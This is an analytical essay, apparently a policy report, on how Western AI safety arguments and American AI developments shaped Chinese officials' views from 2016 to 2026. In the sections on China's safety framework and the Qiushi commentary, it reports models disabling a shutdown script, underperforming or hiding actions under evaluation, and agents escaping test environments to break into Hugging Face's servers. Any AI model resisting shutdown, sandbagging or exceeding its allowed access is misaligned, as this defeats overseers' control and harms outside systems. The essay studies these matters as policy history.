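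The Tencent book that discusses the Asilomar principles came out in November 2017, four months after the plan, so it cannot have prompted the plan. The book, written by people from Tencent and the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" on AI. The second phrase probably alludes to the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband in *Journey to the West*.

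CAICT launched the book at a seminar that representatives of the Supreme People's Court attended, and the speakers disagreed. The dean of Tsinghua University's law school thought society should embrace AI and not worry too much, while the head of a communications law institute wanted scholars to tackle the legal problems early. Another chapter of the book described AI ethics as a field where China could stop following other countries and start leading them. The book accepted the safety principles partly as a new way to compete, when the state had already decided that AI mattered.

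Similar ideas then appeared in more official documents. In *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), a Future of Life Institute interview, Ding describes a 2018 white paper on AI standards in which government bodies and companies wanted AI's design goals to match the interests and ethics of most people. In May 2019 the Beijing laboratory BAAI, several universities and three large technology companies published the Beijing AI Principles. They called for countries and companies to avoid a malicious AI race and encouraged research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

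BAAI began building Wudao, its series of very large models, about 17 months later. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in the meantime, and Wudao closely resembled it. GPT-3 is therefore a much better explanation for Wudao than an attention hazard, in which thinking about AGI's dangers would have made the laboratory want AGI.

Ding doubts that safety is a specifically Western subject, since everyone wants machines to be reliable and controllable. Some Chinese thinkers had reached strong conclusions of their own. Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, argued in a China Computer Federation publication that researchers should not even attempt "strong AI". Ding said that nobody had really looked at the essay before he and his colleagues searched for it, and that finding it had changed his view of the Chinese debate. In 2019 he still thought China probably had no equivalent of the Future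 of Life Institute or of Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

### Musk's visit and the scientists' dialogues

Musk has made the most direct claim that a warning about superintelligence reached senior Chinese officials. He met several ministers in Beijing at the end of May 2023. In July he told two members of the US Congress, in an online discussion, that he had warned Chinese leaders that a superintelligence could end up running the country instead of the Communist Party. He thought the argument had made an impression.

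Musk's argument was shrewd because the party is so concerned with staying in power. But the account of it comes from Musk himself, and China's public summaries of his meetings dealt with electric cars and foreign investment. He also said after the trip that China would soon begin to regulate AI, although the CAC had published draft rules on generative AI seven weeks before he arrived. The Politburo had endorsed general AI a month before his visit.

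Scientists provided a more lasting channel for these arguments. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, attended the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western scientists worried about AI. The group met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed "red lines" for AI. Under these, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers.

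China's government entered the discussion in November 2023, when it sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, to the Bletchley summit. There China joined the United States and more than 20 other countries in declaring that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm and that people might be unable to control them as intended. Singer and Sheehan write that "AI safety" in China had until then mostly meant control of online content.

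Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, connects many of these people. Its founder, Brian Tse, supplied the points about low Chinese participation that Ding published in 2018. Concordia reports on Chinese safety work for foreign readers and runs a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Tse on the 14-member steering committee for an international exchange on AI safety, along with Bengio, Russell, Yao and three other scholars at Chinese institutions. One of those three, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, which gives him a formal position from which to advise the state.

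The highest known channel for these arguments is Zheng Nanning, the scientist who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a report on the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, notes that Zheng warned there that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement. This is compatible with his earlier view that machines could never completely replace people, since a machine could escape control without being able to do everything a human can. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to warn about AI, discussed safety privately with Chinese officials during the conference.

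### Arguments and attention in order

| Rise in state attention | Safety ideas already in China | Highest known audience by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17, the national plan | Bostrom's book, the Boao conversation | Scientists and executives |
| Early 2023, response to ChatGPT | Also the Beijing AI Principles and work by a few Chinese scholars | Legislators, in Tan's 2018 lecture |
| 2025, Politburo session and AI Plus | Also the Bletchley declaration and the scientists' dialogues | Ministers, and the Politburo's lecturer |

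The safety arguments were available in China in 2016 and early 2023, but the people who took them seriously had little access to leaders, as far as is known. Stronger channels to leaders opened after April 2023, by which time the Politburo had already endorsed general AI. 2025 was the only time a well-connected group of safety-minded scientists existed before the state's attention rose.

If an adviser had cited the danger of superintelligence as a reason for China to build it, that would be good evidence of influence. Pan Yunhe quoted Hawking's warning in 2016, and Tan Tieniu used figures from Bostrom's institute in 2018. These are partial evidence, but neither man concluded that the first country to build a superintelligence would dominate the rest.

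Advisers also speak privately, and few have published accounts of how they persuaded anyone. Zheng's April lecture to the Politburo remains secret, so he may have said the same things there as at the conference in July. He may also have prompted Xi's warning at the April session about "unprecedented" risks. If so, a safety argument had reached the top of the Party, but Xi took it as a reason for caution rather than for building AI faster.

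### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Safety arguments are much easier to find in Chinese risk policy. TC260, a standards committee guided by the CAC, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the annual updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. TC260's introduction to its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had announced shortly before the Bletchley summit.

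The 2024 framework included a short passage on losing control of AI. It said one could not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and competing with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo. The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to protect human survival.

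These passages are strong evidence of influence from Western AI safety arguments. The idea that an AI would gather resources and power whatever its purpose comes from the safety literature, as does the idea of a sudden leap in intelligence, which Bostrom called a fast takeoff. Self-replication and power-seeking were also among the red lines that scientists had proposed in Beijing six months before the first framework. The mention of self-awareness is weaker evidence, because Bostrom's argument doesn't require a conscious machine and the idea is more familiar from films. The drafters probably drew on popular fears too.

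The Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour that researchers had already reported. One model altered or disabled a shutdown script so that it could continue its task. Others deliberately did worse on tests, or hid what they had done, once they detected that they were being evaluated. Some broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework attributes these cases only to "industry reports", but the shutdown case closely matches an experiment that Palisade Research, an American safety group, published in 2025. The break-ins match what OpenAI's agents did to the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

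In the preface, the drafters go further and say they see signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement. They ask people to watch whether its pace and direction will exceed human foresight and control, and they repeat a 2025 instruction to study common guidelines for catastrophic risks. The paper *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that the committee accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe either by helping people build weapons of mass destruction or by escaping its makers' control.

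None of this replaced the state's economic aims. In the section on principles, the drafters call innovation the "first priority". They also list American export controls as a safety risk, because cutting off chips and software can disrupt Chinese AI. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the same list can include rogue AI and supply chain disruptions.

The framework is also guidance, which companies may ignore. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about the third version, the law professor Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. He expects firms to follow it partly to win customers' trust. Firmer rules have begun to appear for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies told developers to make sure they can detect, stop and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Officials are also drafting a mandatory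 national standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

The Carnegie Endowment reads the 2025 framework as describing how technical experts and policy advisers understand AI's risks. Their views may differ from those of the leaders, and experts in other parts of the state have ranked the dangers differently. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT weighed risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and gave loss of control over AGI only "medium-low priority". It considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and ranked it below data leaks from chatbots. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring, and later added deception and loss of control to its tests of AI models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

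### Company promises and a safety association

Around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 16 companies announced safety commitments for the Chinese market. Singer and Sheehan find substantial similarities between these and the Seoul commitments that Zhipu and foreign companies had signed in May 2024. The resemblance is good evidence that ideas from the Western summits had reached Chinese industry within a year. It is weaker evidence of what the companies do, because both sets of commitments are voluntary.

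A few weeks later, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside the Paris AI summit. They presented it as China's counterpart to the government institutes that test advanced models in Britain and the United States. Singer and Sheehan consider its claim of strong government support credible. The association gave foreign institutes the Chinese partner they had wanted since the Bletchley summit.

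Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, to replace the association as the country's main body for AI safety. The 2026 framework supports this expectation, since it names the new organization as the forum for international work.

The West clearly influenced these bodies and promises, but they came after the state had made AI a priority, and their purpose is to limit harm. They show that Chinese officials and companies could adopt parts of the safety argument without treating AGI as a weapon that China had to build first.

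### Safety concerns and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

The most serious objection to the view that China's concern about AI arose independently of Western safety arguments involves the two companies whose products alarmed it. One was DeepMind, which Shane Legg founded in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and feared that it could be lethal. He and Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds much safety research, also invested.

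Concern about AGI also clearly contributed to OpenAI's founding. Early in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In December, he, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI. Musk was worried that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would control AGI. The belief that AGI would be both powerful and dangerous therefore helped create DeepMind, which made AlphaGo, and OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. This was arguably an attention hazard, but the attention came from entrepreneurs in London and San Francisco rather than from the Chinese state.

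In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Ding said that China had nothing at the level of DeepMind or OpenAI, which he described as almost unique because profits and share prices did not seem to matter to them. This freedom let them spend years on research without an obvious product. Investors who cared about AGI for its own sake made that freedom easier to obtain.

Other companies would probably have built similar systems eventually. Facebook was developing its own Go program when AlphaGo won, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 2017. But Google had not released a comparable chatbot by November 2022, so without OpenAI, one might well have arrived a year or more later. ChatGPT did more than anything else to interest the Chinese government in large models. The objection is therefore stronger for 2023 than for 2017, when slow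 economic growth and an ambitious science ministry were also pushing the state towards AI.

The objection therefore shows that the safety community contributed to China's attention to AI, and its members may also have affected that attention through American chip policy. The objection is much weaker against the claim that Beijing reached its view without hearing the community's arguments. Officials reacted to AlphaGo's Go match and to ChatGPT, and would have reacted the same way if the founders of the companies that built them had wanted only to get rich. Silence about AGI in 2016 or 2022 would have changed little, because those companies already existed.

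### American race writing

In 2019 Thiel called AI a military technology and accused Google of helping China with it. Ding was baffled, since Thiel had funded organisations that worried about an AI race of this kind. American authors have since made the same case at greater length, in writing that Chinese officials can read.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" is the best known. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI. According to Transformer, he predicted AGI by about 2027 and warned that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually "wake up" to its importance. He wanted the United States to spend around a trillion dollars on computing and power. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

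These texts could have an effect that the safety literature had not clearly had, because they said openly that the winner would gain lasting power. Chinese technology media covered Aschenbrenner's essay, and a foreign ministry or intelligence service would be unlikely to overlook a public recommendation to Congress. A reader in Beijing might reasonably conclude that Washington was about to start a race, whether or not AGI was close.

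Neither text can explain the state's attention in 2017 or 2023, because both came out later. They could have contributed to it in 2025, but that year's policies show little sign of their influence. According to Transformer, the AI Plus policy of August 2025, issued nine months after the commission's report, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In *People's Daily*, China's economic planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Officials who had accepted Aschenbrenner's argument might have hidden it, but they would probably not have left scarce computing power spread across many companies and regions.

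In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. An analyst in Beijing who relied on American companies for news of American plans could be misled in the same way.

Transformer describes only one specific Chinese reaction, and it was to a later document, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The administration published the plan in July 2025, while Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark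 cannot establish how officials reacted, but a government that already wanted AI for its economy had less reason to slow down if its rival was promising to win.

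## Chinese leaders and the superintelligence debate, 2026

In September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to an American executive's warning about AI two days after the executive published it. Until then, evidence that such warnings had reached senior Chinese officials was mostly indirect. The spokesman's response was hostile, but other parts of the state and the Party press were by then seriously discussing the same dangers.

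### The five-year plan and the Party press

Xi Jinping called AI "epoch-making" in January 2026, but the term doesn't make clear whether he expected a new kind of mind or a new kind of industry. The 15th five-year plan, which came out in March, reads more like a description of a new kind of industry. Its main passage on AI, which Yang Jianlei (2026) quotes in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript*, is about using China's data, its complete range of industries and its many possible applications to extend the AI Plus campaign and bring about a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces.

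The plan mentioned general AI only in a brief clause about exploring "development paths," which readers argued over that spring. People who had hoped for or feared a national commitment to AGI found the plan subdued, because exploring development paths did not commit anyone to achieving AGI.

Yang's own essay, published in June, shows how someone could think AI hugely important without believing in superintelligence. He describes AI as a statistical system that compresses data and finds patterns in it, not a mysterious "digital life". In Marxist terms, he says, it is a tool of production, with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility. He warns that misunderstanding this, by panicking about machines replacing people or by worshipping algorithms, could lead to "strategic misjudgement". He sees the contest with the West as one of turning electricity and computing power into useful results,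 and expects China's power grid and factories to help. An official who agreed with him would have little reason to race towards superintelligence or to fear it.

The Party press also published the opposite view. On 9 January *People's Daily* ran a conversation with Zeng Yi, who is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, under a headline about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In July he told a forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, according to *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). Zeng does not speak for the government, but the Party's main newspaper had given him a platform eight months before the American warnings became world news.

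### Alarm over Mythos

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software by itself. According to Mint, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, told Elon Musk online that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year, while IAPS, an American think tank, expected one in February 2027. In August, Z.ai said it had built one.

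This is the clearest case in 2026 of an American development making Beijing want a more powerful model. People who worry about attention hazards can fairly count it as one, as they can Anthropic's statements about self-improvement. But any government would want to know about a machine that breaks into computers, so the hacking ability was probably enough to alarm officials without a theory of superintelligence.

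Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that Beijing was unusually well prepared for such models. Chinese companies already had to test their models, mainly for political content, and submit the results. Officials worried about cyberattacks could use the same system to test models' hacking abilities, so their concern might appear in new test requirements before it appeared in any speech.

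### Xi's speech in Shanghai

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that can gallop a thousand *li* (500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control at all times.

Much of this list repeats what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025. The main addition was human control, which makes one of his "unprecedented" risks more specific. China had already used that phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, but Xi gave it more authority by saying it himself. He also asked how people would live with machines once machines began to think, which assumes more about AI than Yang would have accepted. He then criticised countries that put their own security above everyone else's, which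 Mint reads as a jab at the American chip controls.

The first commentaries on the speech kept to familiar problems. Two days after it, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a commentary that listed biased algorithms, users who see only one point of view, and misuse of data. The writer thought that stability without speed was stagnation and that speed without stability was reckless, but did not mention machines escaping control.

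A second, very different commentary appeared on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with relaxed safeguards and no direct access to the internet. The models escaped the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. The commentary compared them to a pupil who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. OpenAI says that on 20 July it identified its own agents as the likely attackers, so Xi cannot have been responding to that discovery when he spoke on 17 July.

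The commentary described Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible uses up more and more of the Earth, without any malice towards people. The writer drew the lesson that a system can be dangerous even if everything it says is harmless, because hundreds or thousands of small actions can add up to a plan its designers never imagined. The commentary also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the objection of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. It concluded that a growing number of people regarded the risk as real.

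An article on a Party website explained and largely accepted one of the best-known arguments of the AI safety community. But its headline question was who should take the blame if AI escaped control, and the writer blamed American policy for leaving safety to the market. The writer's proposed remedy was better rules and guardrails, and "by no means" a refusal to develop AI.

### The warnings of September

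In early September a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build something that could destroy humanity. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* notes that other researchers had resigned with similar warnings for years, but Coxon's spread much further. Chinese media followed the story closely. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Global Times* report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The *Global Times* report appeared on 10 September, two days after the American original.

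On the same day Guancha published a long account of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and did not treat his concerns as an American trick. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) explains his view that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, so even the people who train a model cannot say exactly how it reaches an answer. One way to supervise a model is to read the notes it writes while reasoning. Pachocki thought this was becoming harder, because a model's reasoning increasingly mixes with its use of tools and its exchanges with people and thousands of other AI agents. He admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem.

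On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing improvements in AI so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", as quoted by Noahpinion. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. But Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world, and that Washington should keep its chip controls and other measures to slow China down.

Chinese officials and state media focused on the second part. *Global Times* wrote the next day that the proposal sounded reasonable but had a "hidden agenda", according to a *Newsweek* report carried by the Bulgarian site Vesti. On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman called American demands for a slowdown "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival.

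This was a rejection of the proposed slowdown more than of the danger. Also on 14 September, the committee guided by China's internet regulator published its third AI safety framework, which included examples of models that deceive their testers. A government can believe that AI might escape control and still distrust a competitor whose proposed solution is to keep China behind. Anthropic's upcoming public share sale gave Chinese readers another reason for doubt.

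The ministry's answer was convenient too. A joint slowdown might make the American lead permanent, so a country trying to catch up has an interest in calling the danger exaggerated. But Chinese models also posed the danger. A British government institute had found in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get out of a test environment, Prothom Alo reports.

Many people in China's AI industry were even more hostile than the ministry. Zhang describes the comments on the blog post by Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer who distrusts Anthropic. Some readers called Amodei's warnings alarmist, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang is especially worried that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best have begun to conclude that those researchers care only about opposing China.

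### Chen Yixin's article

Chen Yixin, who heads China's main intelligence agency as minister of state security, published an article on AI on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. His article appeared in a magazine, *China Cybersecurity*, so he had almost certainly finished it before the essay came out.

*Newsweek* lists six risks from the article. "Political security", meaning the Party's hold on power, comes first, because enemies could use AI models outside China's control to spread false or harmful messages. The others are attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of sensitive data by foreign spies, foreign restrictions on technology, problems of social control, and AI in war. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious threats to Chinese infrastructure. As Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Chen did not mention human extinction.

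Chen worried about hostile people using AI, and hardly at all about AI acting on its own. The American laboratories had therefore influenced one of China's most powerful security officials mainly through their products. His reasoning also supports building more AI. If foreign models are dangerous because China does not control them, the obvious defence is to have Chinese models that are just as good. This is a kind of race for security against hackers and spies, and it doesn't require believing that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the rest.

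### The Washington summit

Xi met President Trump in Washington later that month. Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", and after the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this.

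*Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the fuller statement, in which the foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to call the technology artificial intelligence. The exchange is poor evidence that Chinese leaders had come to believe in superintelligence. Trump was using the word for the whole field, including ordinary chatbots, and his executive order of 29 September gave regulators 60 days to define it.

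At least one Chinese scholar, Jiang Yuhao, took the new name as a sign of American hype. He argued in a policy journal that the name did nothing about AI's real weakness, which was that AI had so far raised productivity mainly in the technology industry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) also reports his view that current models can handle only work that people can put into explicit rules.

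The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next session due in November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The attack on Hugging Face made the purpose of such a channel clear. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would need a way to learn that the attack was not deliberate. The governments had gone further than in their stalled 2024 talks in Geneva, without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or how fast to develop it.

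### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November *Qiushi* itself published the year's strongest warning. According to jacquesthibs's summary of the article, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The English phrase comes from I. J. Good, but the Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, is less exact. *Baofa* can describe an eruption, an epidemic or any sudden growth, and some Chinese readers prefer the translation "intelligence burst".

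The ambiguity matters less here than with *tongyong rengong zhineng* because the rest of the claim is specific. A general boom in AI would not by itself threaten human survival, but a machine that becomes much more capable and has the wrong goals might. That combination comes from the safety literature.

How much the article reveals about the leadership is open to dispute. Sheehan considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee and regularly prints Xi's speeches, and many officials read it. Its editors would probably not publish a claim about human survival if they thought the leaders would find it absurd.

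Others could read the article as the journal's own opinion, with no change of policy behind it. It doesn't call for slower development, and Xi did not speak of human survival when he met Trump three days later. *Qiushi*'s website had already described loss of control as a real risk in July, so the November article continued an existing line in the Party press. The article is good evidence that officials may now discuss extinction from AI openly, but much weaker evidence that they are making plans based on that risk.

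### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. It was their third meeting of the year and lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Earlier that day, Trump had told the other leaders that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful handling. He also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

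The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, without explaining what they were. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders thought that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024 Xi had agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The position Bessent described covers far more weapons, but neither government has published a text.

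The Chinese account was much shorter. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's summary, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi was repeating a phrase from his July speech. In the interview where he described the agreement, Bessent also said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

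### Prize, danger and suspicion

On 1 December Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, explained Xi's July remarks in *People's Daily*. He listed risks ranging from chatbots that invent facts to systems that escape control. He wanted high-risk systems to have special monitoring, permanent records and a human who could step in. His article and the year's other main statements show how much Chinese writers and officials differed about the danger.

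| Date | Source | Main danger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Xi | Misuse, and AI outside human control | Laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency plans |
| 24 July | *Qiushi*'s website | Agents that pursue a goal in unforeseen ways | Guardrails and limits on agents, with continued development |
| 13 September | Chen | Foreign models in hostile hands | Stronger AI security |
| 16 November | *Qiushi* | AI with goals at odds with human expectations | No call for a slowdown |
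| 1 December | Zhang Hongshi | Everything from invented facts to loss of control | Rules for every stage of a system's life |

Concern about losing control clearly grew, or at least became easier to express. The American warnings of September cannot have started this, because Xi's speech and the July commentary came first. Some of the official language may have been meant for foreigners, since Xi spoke at an international conference and a summit. But *Qiushi* and *People's Daily* are written mainly for readers in China, and Chinese officials have little reason to alarm their colleagues just to impress Washington.

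The warnings seem to have done less to make Beijing want superintelligence. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica podcast, told Think Big Picture's *Chips, spies and a lame duck* that Chinese observers understand that American hawks define winning as building AI that can improve itself and leaving the other country far behind. They also notice that the same Americans tend to favour closed models and chip controls. Beijing's reluctance to let in American chips suggests that its leaders had not accepted the hawks' argument. Mythos did make officials want to catch up, but in a particular skill that they could see for themselves.

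The most direct response to the warnings was suspicion, which the chip controls had made more likely. Amodei added to it by calling for both caution and continued restrictions on China in the same essay. A similar warning from someone who wanted China to have more chips might have been better received, as Hinton's was on a Party website.

Officials also had a more immediate worry, unrelated to superintelligence. Sheehan wrote in May that fear of AI taking people's jobs had risen sharply in China over two years and had apparently reached senior leaders. They worried about both unemployment and the public's anxiety. That concern gives the government reason to manage how quickly companies adopt AI, but not to limit how capable the models become. A limit on capability would affect projects such as Z.ai's "fully self-training system", to which no Chinese regulator is publicly known to have objected.
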